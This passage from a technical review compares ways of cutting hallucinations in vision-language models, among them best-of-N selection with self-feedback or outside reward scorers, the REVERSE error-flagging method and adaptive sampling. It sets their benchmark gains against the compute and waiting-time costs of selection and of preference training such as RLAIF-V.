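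Many of these differences amount to only a few answers. MHumanEval has 146 prompts, so selection fixed a net seven answers for the 7B model and nine for the 12B model. On MMHal-Bench, it fixed a net four and six. The two benchmarks share 96 prompts, so their results are not independent. The pattern of improvement across measures is more convincing than the result on any one of them.

The RefoMB results show how misleading scores from a small test can be. Selection raised the 7B model's trustworthiness by 8.5 points on the 99 development instructions but only 4.3 points on the 261 test instructions. The largest development gain was in reasoning about relations, where trustworthiness rose from 42.0% to 63.4% on 14 instructions. On the 38 test instructions of that type, it fell from 39.5% to 38.2%.

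For the 12B model, selection raised trustworthiness on the test split by 2.1 points and lowered the overall win rate by 0.7 points, or about two instructions. That drop is too small to establish a loss of helpfulness, but there is no sign of a gain either. Some categories changed by more than the average. The overall win rate rose from 26.5% to 32.2% on fine details of the image and fell from 39.5% to 31.1% on relations, where trustworthiness didn't change.

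Selection left the 12B model's rate on Object HalBench at 4.5%, or about 13 of the 300 descriptions, although false mentions fell slightly, from 2.9% to 2.6%. Perhaps all 16 candidates for those images contained a false object, in which case no scorer could have helped, or perhaps some candidates were clean and the implicit reward ranked them too low. The second explanation is plausible because OmniLMM labeled its own training data. Yu and colleagues don't report the pool ceiling, which would show how much each explanation contributes.

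The same selection was not tested on the original model. The earlier test on the original LLaVA 1.5 7B used the 12B model's reward instead and has no exact figures. Sampling 32 answers from the original LLaVA and ranking them by the trained 7B model's reward would complete the test for the 7B model without further training. Until then, the results show that selection can help after training, but not whether the gains are additive or even whether training improves on selection alone.

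The decoding method could also affect the size of the gain. Yu and colleagues drew the candidates by nucleus sampling, which picks each token at random from the most probable ones and makes the candidates more varied. If the single answers came from greedy decoding, which often produces fewer hallucinations, selection must make up that difference before it shows any gain.

### Why self-feedback resembles weaker regularization

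Self-feedback ranks answers by how much more likely training made them, so selecting the highest-ranked answer continues in the direction training took. Combining two results from earlier sections makes this precise. The ideal DPO-trained model multiplies the reference model's probability of each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. Soft best-of-N, with enough candidates, multiplies the sampling model's probability by $e^{s/\tau}$ and rescales.

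In self-feedback, the sampling model is the trained model $\pi_\theta$. Leaving out length normalization for now, the score is $s = \beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. The distribution of selected answers is then

$$\pi_{\text{sel}} \;\propto\; \pi_\theta \, e^{s/\tau} \;=\; \pi_\theta \left(\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right)^{\beta/\tau} \;=\; \pi_{\text{ref}} \left(\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right)^{\lambda}, \qquad \lambda = 1 + \frac{\beta}{\tau}.$$

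If training reached its optimum, the ratio $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$, so

$$\pi_{\text{sel}} \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}} \, e^{\lambda r/\beta} \;=\; \pi_{\text{ref}} \, e^{r/(\beta/\lambda)}.$$

This is the ideal DPO model for the same reward with a penalty of $\beta/\lambda$ instead of $\beta$. When $\tau = \beta$, for example, $\lambda$ is 2, so selection has the same effect as halving the penalty for leaving the reference model, from RLAIF-V's 0.1 to 0.05.

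Ordinary best-of-N has no $\tau$, but it has a rough equivalent. If the log-ratios of the trained model's answers to a prompt follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $d$, the best of 32 is on average $2.07d$ above the mean. Each increase of 1 in $\lambda$ raises the mean by $d^2$. These shifts are equal when $\lambda = 1 + 2.07/d$. If $d$ is 2, best-of-32 is about equivalent to halving the penalty.

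Dividing by length changes the exponent from $\beta/\tau$ to $\beta/(\tau T)$ for an answer of $T$ tokens. Selection then corresponds to a single weaker penalty only among candidates of about the same length.

The next table applies this to errors that the labeler catches and errors that it misses. It treats each property separately and assumes that training multiplied the odds of an answer having that property by a fixed factor. Selection then raises this factor to the power $\lambda$.

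| Property of the answer | Change in odds from training | Reference model | Trained model | With selection, $\lambda = 2$ | With selection, $\lambda = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No error that the labeler catches | × 3 | 20% | 43% | 69% | 87% |
| False couch that the labeler accepts | none | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| False couch, in answers that training favors for other reasons | × 1.5 | 60% | 69% | 77% | 84% |

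Selection amplifies the changes that preference training made, including mistakes, and doesn't affect anything else. Catching the mistake about the couch would require a separate check by a more accurate labeler.

Pushing further on the same signal can still be useful if training was too cautious. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, tested this on text-only models. They proved that the ideal models for different penalties are all mixtures of one trained model and its reference model, with the formula for $\pi_{\text{sel}}$ above. Their method approximates these mixtures one token at a time. If $\mathbf{h}_\theta$ and $\mathbf{h}_{\text{ref}}$ are the scores that the trained and reference models give to every possible next token, before conversion to probabilities, the system samples from

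$$\text{softmax}\big[\lambda\, \mathbf{h}_\theta + (1-\lambda)\, \mathbf{h}_{\text{ref}}\big].$$

Setting $\lambda = 1$ gives the trained model, and values above 1 extrapolate beyond it. A larger language model judged 1,000 cases of Reddit post summarization and rated the summaries from some values above 1 better than the trained model's. Models retrained from scratch with correspondingly weaker penalties performed about as well. The original penalty of 0.1 had been too strong for that task.

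Liu and colleagues also give an example of hallucination in which a model had to rewrite arguments for and against forgiving student debt without adding anything. When kept close to the reference model, it added a claim about low-income borrowers. At $\lambda = 2$ its rewrite was faithful, but at $\lambda = 5$ it copied the arguments word for word and inserted stray characters. This is a single example, but it illustrates the danger of weakening the penalty too much. Best-of-N is safer in this respect because it can only return text that the trained model wrote under its normal settings. *DeRaDiff* (2026) extends the method to models that generate images, but neither work tests it on vision-language models.

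The same argument applies when an explicit reward model guides both training and selection. In *InternLM-XComposer2.5-Reward*, Zang, Dong and colleagues (2025) used the same reward model to train a vision-language model by reinforcement learning and then to pick the best of four answers. Selection improved scores on all four chat benchmarks they report. On WildVision, which uses questions from real users, the score was 37.5 before training, 74.6 after it and 77.7 with selection.

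Longer answers don't seem to explain the improvement. The judges in these benchmarks tend to favor length, but selection raised the average answer length only from 274 to 283 tokens. When Zang and colleagues trained without a safeguard against length bias, answers averaged 361 tokens and still scored lower than the selected ones on three of the four benchmarks. So the reward model could still improve answers after the training. However, these benchmarks measure general answer quality rather than hallucination, and the results don't include selection from the original model's answers.

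### Adding a scorer from outside the training

A scorer trained on other data can catch errors that preference training missed. Mañas and colleagues applied MRGD, their sentence-by-sentence method with a separate reward model, to Llama-3.2-Vision 11B. Meta had already trained this model with DPO on preference data that included examples of visual grounding, meaning whether statements match the image. MRGD again chose among 30 versions of each sentence, but this time sampled them at a temperature of 0.2.

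| Llama-3.2-Vision 11B | COCO: false share of object mentions | COCO: captions with a false object | COCO: object recall | AMBER: answers with a false object | AMBER: object recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 5.82 | 20.52 | 71.45 | 35.4 | 66.0 |
| $w = 1$ (hallucination score only) | 4.38 | 15.50 | 69.54 | 25.2 | 65.0 |
| $w = 0.5$ | 4.76 | 16.75 | 71.47 | 28.8 | 68.9 |
| $w = 0$ (recall score only) | 6.89 | 24.50 | 74.13 | 42.2 | 70.7 |

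With the hallucination score alone, false mentions on COCO fell by a quarter and recall fell by about two points. Weighting both scores equally may be better, because it kept most of the improvement in faithfulness, left COCO recall unchanged and raised AMBER recall by almost three points. Asking the model for more accurate and complete descriptions was much less effective. On COCO, it made captions much longer and raised the share of captions with a false object to 25.24%.

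Llama's relative gain was smaller than that of LLaVA 1.5, where the hallucination score alone cut false mentions on COCO by 70%. Preference training is not necessarily the reason, because the two models differ in many other ways, and Mañas and colleagues sampled LLaVA's sentences at a temperature of 1, which gives more varied candidates. SmolVLM-2 had a baseline similar to Llama's and the same low temperature, and its false mentions fell by 29%, close to Llama's 25%. Llama's low initial rate of false mentions and less varied candidates may therefore explain much of the difference from LLaVA.

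Mañas and colleagues note that Llama's recall on COCO is about ten points lower than LLaVA's, and suggest that preference and safety training made Llama more conservative. But they asked LLaVA to describe the image "in detail" and Llama to describe it "in a few sentences", which could also explain the gap. On AMBER, Llama mentioned 66.0% of the objects, compared with 49.3% for LLaVA.

These results are the best evidence here that an outside scorer can improve a preference-trained vision-language model's faithfulness without reducing coverage. They don't show that an outside scorer works better than self-feedback, because Mañas and colleagues did not rank the same candidates by Llama's implicit reward. An outside scorer can also miss the same errors that preference training missed, for instance if the data for both came from similar photographs or the same kind of labeler.

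### Whether training leaves less to select from

Selection needs candidates that differ in faithfulness. Let $p$ be the probability that one answer to a given prompt is clean, and $\bar p$ its average over all prompts. With two candidates and a perfect scorer, the chance of returning a clean answer is $1-(1-p)^2$, which is $p(1-p)$ higher than with one. The average gain is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[p(1-p)] = \bar p\,(1-\bar p) - \mathrm{Var}(p),$$

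where $\mathrm{Var}(p)$ is the variance of $p$ between prompts.

Preference training reduces the possible gain from a second candidate by making most answers free of hallucinations. On Object HalBench, LLaVA 1.5 7B has a hallucination rate of 54.5% before training, which a second candidate can lower by at most 24.8 points. After training, the rate is 10.5%, and a second candidate can lower it by at most 9.4 points. The gain in points is therefore likely to shrink even if training doesn't make the candidates more alike.

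If training also makes the model's answers to the same prompt more alike, the second term grows. In the extreme case, the model always gives a clean answer to 89.5% of prompts and always hallucinates on the rest. Its average hallucination rate is still 10.5%, but selection can't lower it.

Research on text-only models suggests that preference training often makes outputs somewhat less varied. *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning* (2026) reviews studies in which reinforcement learning from preferences produced less variety in wording, sentence structure and meaning than supervised fine-tuning did. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) sampled 16 stories with the same title from a DPO-trained model, and a few words such as "witness" and "global" dominated all of them. A version trained to favor rare but good answers used almost twice as many different words.

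Less variety in wording does not matter for selection if the candidates still differ in which facts they get wrong. More worryingly, *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that reinforcement learning reduced the number of different final answers that models gave, even on questions they had not yet solved. A varied pool would help most on those questions.

For vision-language models, by contrast, limited evidence suggests that ordinary DPO changes a model so little that it probably still produces varied candidates. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* (2025) measured how much training changed a model's token probabilities on 200 answers that GPT-4V had revised. Ordinary DPO changed them only slightly, while the paper's own method changed them nearly ten times as much. But these measurements cover revised answers rather than the model's own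 samples, and RLAIF-V, which trains a model on its own samples for four rounds, may change it more.

RLAIF-V's results suggest that at least its 7B model kept some useful variety in its answers. Selection cut the model's hallucination rate on Object HalBench from 10.5% to 6.8%, so for at least some of the images on which it hallucinated, it could also write a description without hallucinations. A direct test would be to sample the same number of answers from the original and trained models at the same temperature and compare their pool ceilings.

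A developer can counteract narrowing by sampling at a higher temperature, although this also makes the average candidate worse.

### Training a model to flag its own errors

REVERSE trains the model to detect errors, which avoids the problem of a scorer that only repeats what the model learned in training. Wu and colleagues trained it on 1.3 million examples containing 3.8 million correct and 2.9 million altered answers. Each altered answer stops after a false phrase and a mark for "doubtful". The loss excludes the words of the false phrase, so the model learns to flag such phrases without learning to write them. This is supervised fine-tuning rather than preference training, though Wu and colleagues suggest that contrasting true and false phrases may have a similar effect to DPO.

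At inference, the model resamples doubtful phrases at a slightly higher temperature, up to ten times before it goes back further and 50 times in all. The system can also add a hint to the prompt that lists the suspicious phrases. Wu and colleagues added these parts one by one to LLaVA 1.5 7B and tested each version on AMBER, with the following results in percent:

| Version | False share of object mentions | Answers with a false object | Object recall |
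|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 7.8 | 36.4 | 51.0 |
| Training only | 7.2 | 36.3 | 53.2 |
| Training and resampling | 6.0 | 30.5 | 51.0 |
| Training, resampling and hints | 6.0 | 30.4 | 52.2 |

Training alone hardly changed how many answers contained a false object, but it raised recall. Most of the improvement in faithfulness came from resampling, and the hints recovered some of the recall lost in resampling. Unlike in RLAIF-V, training mattered mainly because it created the checker. The fourth combination, resampling without training, isn't possible in this design because the original model doesn't produce the marks. The trained model could still check the original model's phrases.

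The marks seem to be informative. In the 37% of AMBER answers that never triggered a correction, 5.1% of object mentions were false, compared with an average of 7.2%. But a checker the model has learned can also be too strict, most clearly on HaloQuest, a benchmark of questions designed to provoke hallucinations. The table gives LLaVA 1.5 7B's accuracy on HaloQuest in percent, at the same two thresholds as the earlier AMBER results.

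| Type of question | Original | REVERSE, moderate threshold | REVERSE, strict threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| False premise about the image | 17.1 | 31.8 | 29.4 |
| Too little information in the image | 10.7 | 26.9 | 58.8 |
| Answerable but visually difficult | 39.5 | 31.5 | 18.7 |

REVERSE did much better on questions that the model should not answer directly. When the model returned an empty answer, the system prompted it again to identify the false premise or missing information, so part of this gain may come from the second prompt rather than from resampling. On difficult answerable questions, accuracy fell by a fifth with the moderate threshold and by more than half with the strict one. The other two models that Wu and colleagues tested, LLaVA-MORE 8B and Qwen2.5-VL 3B, also lost about ten points or more on these questions.

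## Compute cost of selection and of training

Preference training uses compute once, while selection uses it for every answer. Generating 32 candidates takes 32 times as much compute as generating one, but if 32 GPUs each generate one at the same time, the user waits only slightly longer.

### What each scorer has to compute

If a system generates 32 candidate answers with ten claims each, a direct claim check adds 384 calls. It needs 32 calls to split the answers into claims, 32 to turn the claims into questions, and 320 yes/no queries to the labeler model.

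Self-feedback needs only one pass through the reference model for each candidate, because the system can save the trained model's token probabilities during generation. The reference model doesn't have to generate anything, so it can process a whole candidate at once. However, the system has to keep both models in memory. A separate reward model also processes each candidate once, but it can be much smaller. The one in MRGD has 3 billion parameters.

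These calls differ greatly in size. Jeddi, Le and colleagues (2026), in *AVIS*, give an approximate formula for the compute that a vision-language model uses to write $K$ answers about one image. Without their method for shortening the image input, it is

$$F \approx F_v + C\,(n_v + n_q + K\,T).$$

$F_v$ is the compute used by the visual encoder and $C$ is the compute the language model uses per token. The image takes up $n_v$ tokens, the question $n_q$ and each answer $T$. The image and question count only once because the model can store the result of processing them and reuse it for every answer.

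The next table applies this idea to the three scorers, using the compute for one ordinary answer as the unit. It assumes that the image takes up 600 tokens, that an answer, its set of ten claims and its set of ten questions take up 120 tokens each, and that compute per token is proportional to model size. The model sizes are those of RLAIF-V's 7B setup (7 billion parameters for the writer, 8 billion for splitting and conversion, and 34 billion for the labeler) and MRGD's reward model. The calculation leaves out the visual encoder and the prompt instructions.

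| Scorer for 32 candidates | Calls after generation | Total compute if each model processes the image once | Total compute if every call processes the image again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct claim check | 384 | 61 | 1,378 |
| Self-feedback | 32 | 12 | 64 |
| Small reward model | 32 | 9 | 46 |

Reusing the processed image matters most for direct checks, because each question is only about 12 tokens long and would otherwise require processing another 600 image tokens. Even with reuse, checking takes about nine times as much compute as writing the candidates. Writing uses 6 of the 61 units, the labeler uses 30, and splitting and conversion use 24. A 7B labeler would reduce the total to about 37, though its verdicts would probably be less accurate. Checking each shared claim only once, as Best-of-Evidence does, would also reduce compute. Sampling ten reasoned answers per claim would increase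 it, because 3,200 written outputs would replace the 320 short queries.

Extra candidates add relatively less compute when the image is high-resolution. If the image takes up 3,000 tokens, writing 32 answers uses 2.2 times as much compute as writing one, compared with 6.2 times for the 600-token image.

### How long the user waits

Compute is a poor guide to waiting time because a model reads existing text in parallel but writes one token after another. A system can write all the candidates as one batch, but a larger batch tends to take longer. Jacobson, Xie and Frazier (2026) explain in *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* that some answers may have to wait for free capacity, that the batch isn't finished until its longest answer is, and that each step slows down when the server processes more texts together. Other users' requests add to the delay, so the same selection procedure can take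 longer at busy times of day.

A direct claim check adds three stages that have to run in order, since the system can't check a claim before extracting it. If the system selects among complete answers, the user also sees nothing until the end, whereas a system that selects sentence by sentence can display each sentence as soon as it has chosen it.

Mañas and colleagues timed MRGD with LLaVA 1.5 7B on a single A100 GPU. A caption took 1.35 seconds on average with greedy decoding, 6.79 seconds with 10 candidates per sentence and 14.78 seconds with 30. With 30 candidates, the model generated about 30 times as much text but took only 11 times as long, because it generated the candidates in batches.

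The first ten candidates gave most of the benefit, lowering the share of false object mentions on COCO from 15.05% to 5.76% and adding 5.4 seconds. Going from 10 to 30 candidates added another 8 seconds and lowered the share only to 4.53%. Selecting after each sentence needs far fewer candidates than ranking complete captions. The reward model runs more often, but each run is a single pass through a smaller model.

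A wait of 15 seconds hardly matters to a developer captioning a photo archive overnight, but it matters much more to a person with impaired vision who relies on a smartphone with little computing power.

### What training costs

Yu and colleagues report the time that RLAIF-V took on a machine with eight A100s:

| Model | Data collection | Training | Total GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF-V 7B | 48 hours | 6 hours | 432 |
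| RLAIF-V 12B | 50 hours | 8 hours | 464 |

Data collection (generating candidates and checking their claims) took 89% of the time for the 7B model and 86% for the 12B model. Making the small model that splits answers and generates questions took 1.7 hours on the same kind of machine, or about 14 GPU-hours, which the totals may already include.

Yu and colleagues reduced the compute needed by using at most two preference pairs per instruction, which they found made the results only slightly worse. They also collected new feedback only once in each of the four rounds, for 4,000 instructions per round. They explain in the first preprint that collecting it at every training step would take a lot of compute and make training unstable.

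Training a scorer can take much less compute than training the model that writes the answers. Mañas and colleagues trained their reward model in about nine minutes on eight H100s, or 1.2 GPU-hours. Zhang and colleagues trained PSRD's scorer, which is smaller still, in 7.5 hours on eight RTX 4090s, which are slower consumer GPUs. They trained it because asking the full vision-language model to judge every phrase would have been too slow. The first figure excludes producing the preference data, and the second excludes labeling.

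### When training becomes cheaper than selection

Let $C_T$ be the one-time cost of preference training, $C_S$ the one-time cost of building a scorer, and $\Delta$ the extra compute that selection uses per answer. Training is cheaper overall once the number of answers exceeds

$$Q^* = \frac{C_T - C_S}{\Delta}.$$

RLAIF-V used 432 GPU-hours, or about 1.56 million GPU-seconds. MRGD with 30 candidates adds 13.43 seconds per caption to greedy decoding, so its added GPU time equals RLAIF-V's after about 116,000 captions. With 10 candidates, it adds 5.44 seconds per caption and reaches the same total after about 286,000. These figures leave out the training of MRGD's reward model because it took only as much GPU time as about 320 captions. A service that writes 1,000 captions a day would reach 116,000 in about four months, and one that writes 100,000 a day would do so in just over a day.

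This is only an illustration, because it combines two studies that used their hardware differently and relied on different scorers. Both methods reduced the share of LLaVA 1.5's AMBER answers with a false object to about 16%, but the quality of their results still differs. If the server can work on other requests at the same time, a caption uses less GPU time than its elapsed time suggests. If sharing the GPU halved the extra GPU time per caption, the break-even point would double to about 232,000.

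RLAIF-V's figures alone are enough to estimate when selection with direct claim checks would use as much compute as training. Data collection for the 7B model took 384 GPU-hours for 16,000 instructions, or about 86 GPU-seconds each. A system that generated and checked candidates for users' prompts in the same way would reach the training total of 432 GPU-hours, which includes data collection, after about 18,000 prompts. This number is low because training consists mostly of running the same claim check on 16,000 prompts.

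The description of the method doesn't give a value for $n$, the number of training candidates per instruction. The break-even estimate assumes a system that also checks $n$ candidates per prompt, and checking twice as many would halve the break-even point. If $n$ was 10, each candidate took about 9 GPU-seconds to write and check, and best-of-32 selection by claim score would use nearly five GPU-minutes per prompt. A newer labeler or more efficient software could change these times a lot.

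Self-feedback requires a trained model, so it has no break-even point with training. A developer first spends the 432 GPU-hours on training and then, in the illustration above, uses about 12 times the usual compute for every answer. The developer therefore has to decide whether the further reduction in hallucinations justifies the extra compute. Yu and colleagues limited the number of candidates to limit the resources needed for evaluation.

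Several practical matters can shift the comparison:

- **Existing preference data.** A developer who can use published pairs pays only for the training itself. For RLAIF-V 7B, that is 48 GPU-hours, which MRGD with 30 candidates would use up after about 12,900 captions.
- **Model updates.** Each new base model needs its own preference training. A developer who replaces the model every month and collects new feedback each time would need about 3,900 captions a day to break even. MRGD's reward model, by contrast, worked with three different vision-language models without retraining.
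- **Uneven demand.** Selection needs the most computing power when the most users are waiting, whereas a developer can schedule training for when GPUs are free.

### Sampling more only where it helps

Generating a fixed number of candidates wastes compute on prompts that the model answers well the first time. With RLAIF-V's claim score, the system can stop as soon as it finds a candidate with no rejected claims, since no other candidate can score higher.

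In the earlier example, half of the prompts have a 90% chance of a clean answer and the other half have a 1% chance. Suppose that the labeler makes no mistakes and the system writes one candidate at a time, up to 32, stopping at the first clean answer. It needs an average of 1.1 candidates for an easy prompt and 27.5 for a hard one, or 14.3 overall. This is less than half of 32, and the system finds a clean answer as often as it would by writing all 32. But users with hard prompts may wait for up to 32 answers written one after another. Writing eight candidates at a time raises the average to about 18 but limits the wait to four batches.

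Implicit rewards and the scores of most reward models have no known maximum, so the system must estimate whether another sample will probably score higher. *BEACON* (2025) describes a method for text-only models that learns the distribution of rewards for a prompt as it samples. The method stops sampling early if the scores are similar and continues if they vary widely.

Jacobson and colleagues include waiting time in the decision. Their system writes one batch of candidates and then decides whether to write a second. Let $u$ be the share of the model's possible answers to the prompt that score below the best one so far. If the scores don't tie, a second batch of $N_2$ candidates raises this share on average by

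$$\mathrm{EI}(u, N_2) = (1-u) - \frac{1-u^{N_2+1}}{N_2+1}.$$

The system writes the second batch only if

$$\mathrm{EI}(u, N_2) > \lambda_{\text{gen}} N_2 + \lambda_{\text{lat}} \hat{T}_2,$$

where $\hat{T}_2$ is the predicted time for the second batch, and the two constants $\lambda$ set the price of a candidate and of a second of waiting. The first batch's time helps to predict $\hat{T}_2$, since a busy server usually stays busy for the next few seconds.

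Suppose the best answer in the first batch beats 90% of possible answers. Eight more candidates would raise that figure by 3.2 percentage points on average. If the system deducts 0.1 points per candidate and 1 point per second, the deduction for a second batch that takes two seconds is 2.8 points. This is less than the expected gain, so the system should generate the batch. If the server is busy and the batch would take six seconds, the deduction is 6.8 points and the system should stop.

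In simulations with text-only models, this rule reached the same reward as ordinary best-of-N with less candidate generation and waiting time combined. It saved at least as much as rules that ignore waiting time, and more when waiting times varied widely. The formula would need changing for claim scores, which are whole numbers and often tie. The rule also optimizes the scorer's reward, so it can't detect mistakenly high scores.

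AVIS, a method for vision-language models by Jeddi and colleagues, sets the number of answers to sample before the model writes anything. It first removes image tokens that add little new information. A small network then uses the image features to estimate how likely the model is to answer correctly. Based on this estimate, AVIS samples one, three, five or seven answers and takes a majority vote. Jeddi and colleagues trained the network on 5,000 multiple-choice questions that the model had answered ten times each.

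With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, AVIS raised average scores on 12 image benchmarks and six video benchmarks. It used less compute than a single answer from the unmodified model, because removing image tokens saved more compute than the extra answers used. However, these benchmarks test question answering, not hallucination in descriptions. Removing image tokens could be riskier for descriptions, which often mention small objects in the background. The network doesn't take the question as input, so it can't distinguish easy from hard questions about the same photograph.

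AVIS samples most on questions of medium difficulty, which suits majority voting but not necessarily selection with a good scorer. Suppose each answer has a 30% chance of being correct and all the wrong answers agree. A majority vote over seven answers would then be correct only 13% of the time, while selection with a perfect scorer would be correct 92% of the time. A system with a good scorer should therefore sample more answers on hard prompts than AVIS does, but those are also the prompts where extra answers are most likely to make a poor scorer pick a wrong one.

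PSRD rewrites only phrases that score below its threshold, so the amount of computation varies within a single answer. At the strictest threshold that Zhang and colleagues tested, it took about four times as long as M3ID, a decoding method that adjusts token probabilities without searching. Relaxing the threshold made PSRD faster but left more hallucinations in its answers. PSRD caps the number of alternatives, which keeps the worst-case time predictable.

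A service with a fixed amount of compute can also divide it among many requests. *Strategic Scaling of Test-Time Compute* (2025) does this for text-only models by estimating each question's difficulty during sampling and giving more samples to the questions most likely to benefit. This works best for offline jobs such as captioning an archive, where a delay to one item doesn't matter.

Some questions may be best answered without extra samples. Ahmadpour and colleagues found little benefit from selection on perception questions, and suggest adjusting compute to task difficulty and the model's confidence. *On Test-Time Scaling for Vision-Language Models* (Sammani, Chamiti and Deligiannis, 2026) tested nine ways of using extra compute at inference on six benchmarks and found that vision-language models "lose focus when given more compute than necessary". Small models that already performed well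 gained the most, by up to about 30%, and often outperformed larger ones. A developer considering selection for a small model should therefore also compare it with a single answer from a larger model that uses the same amount of compute.
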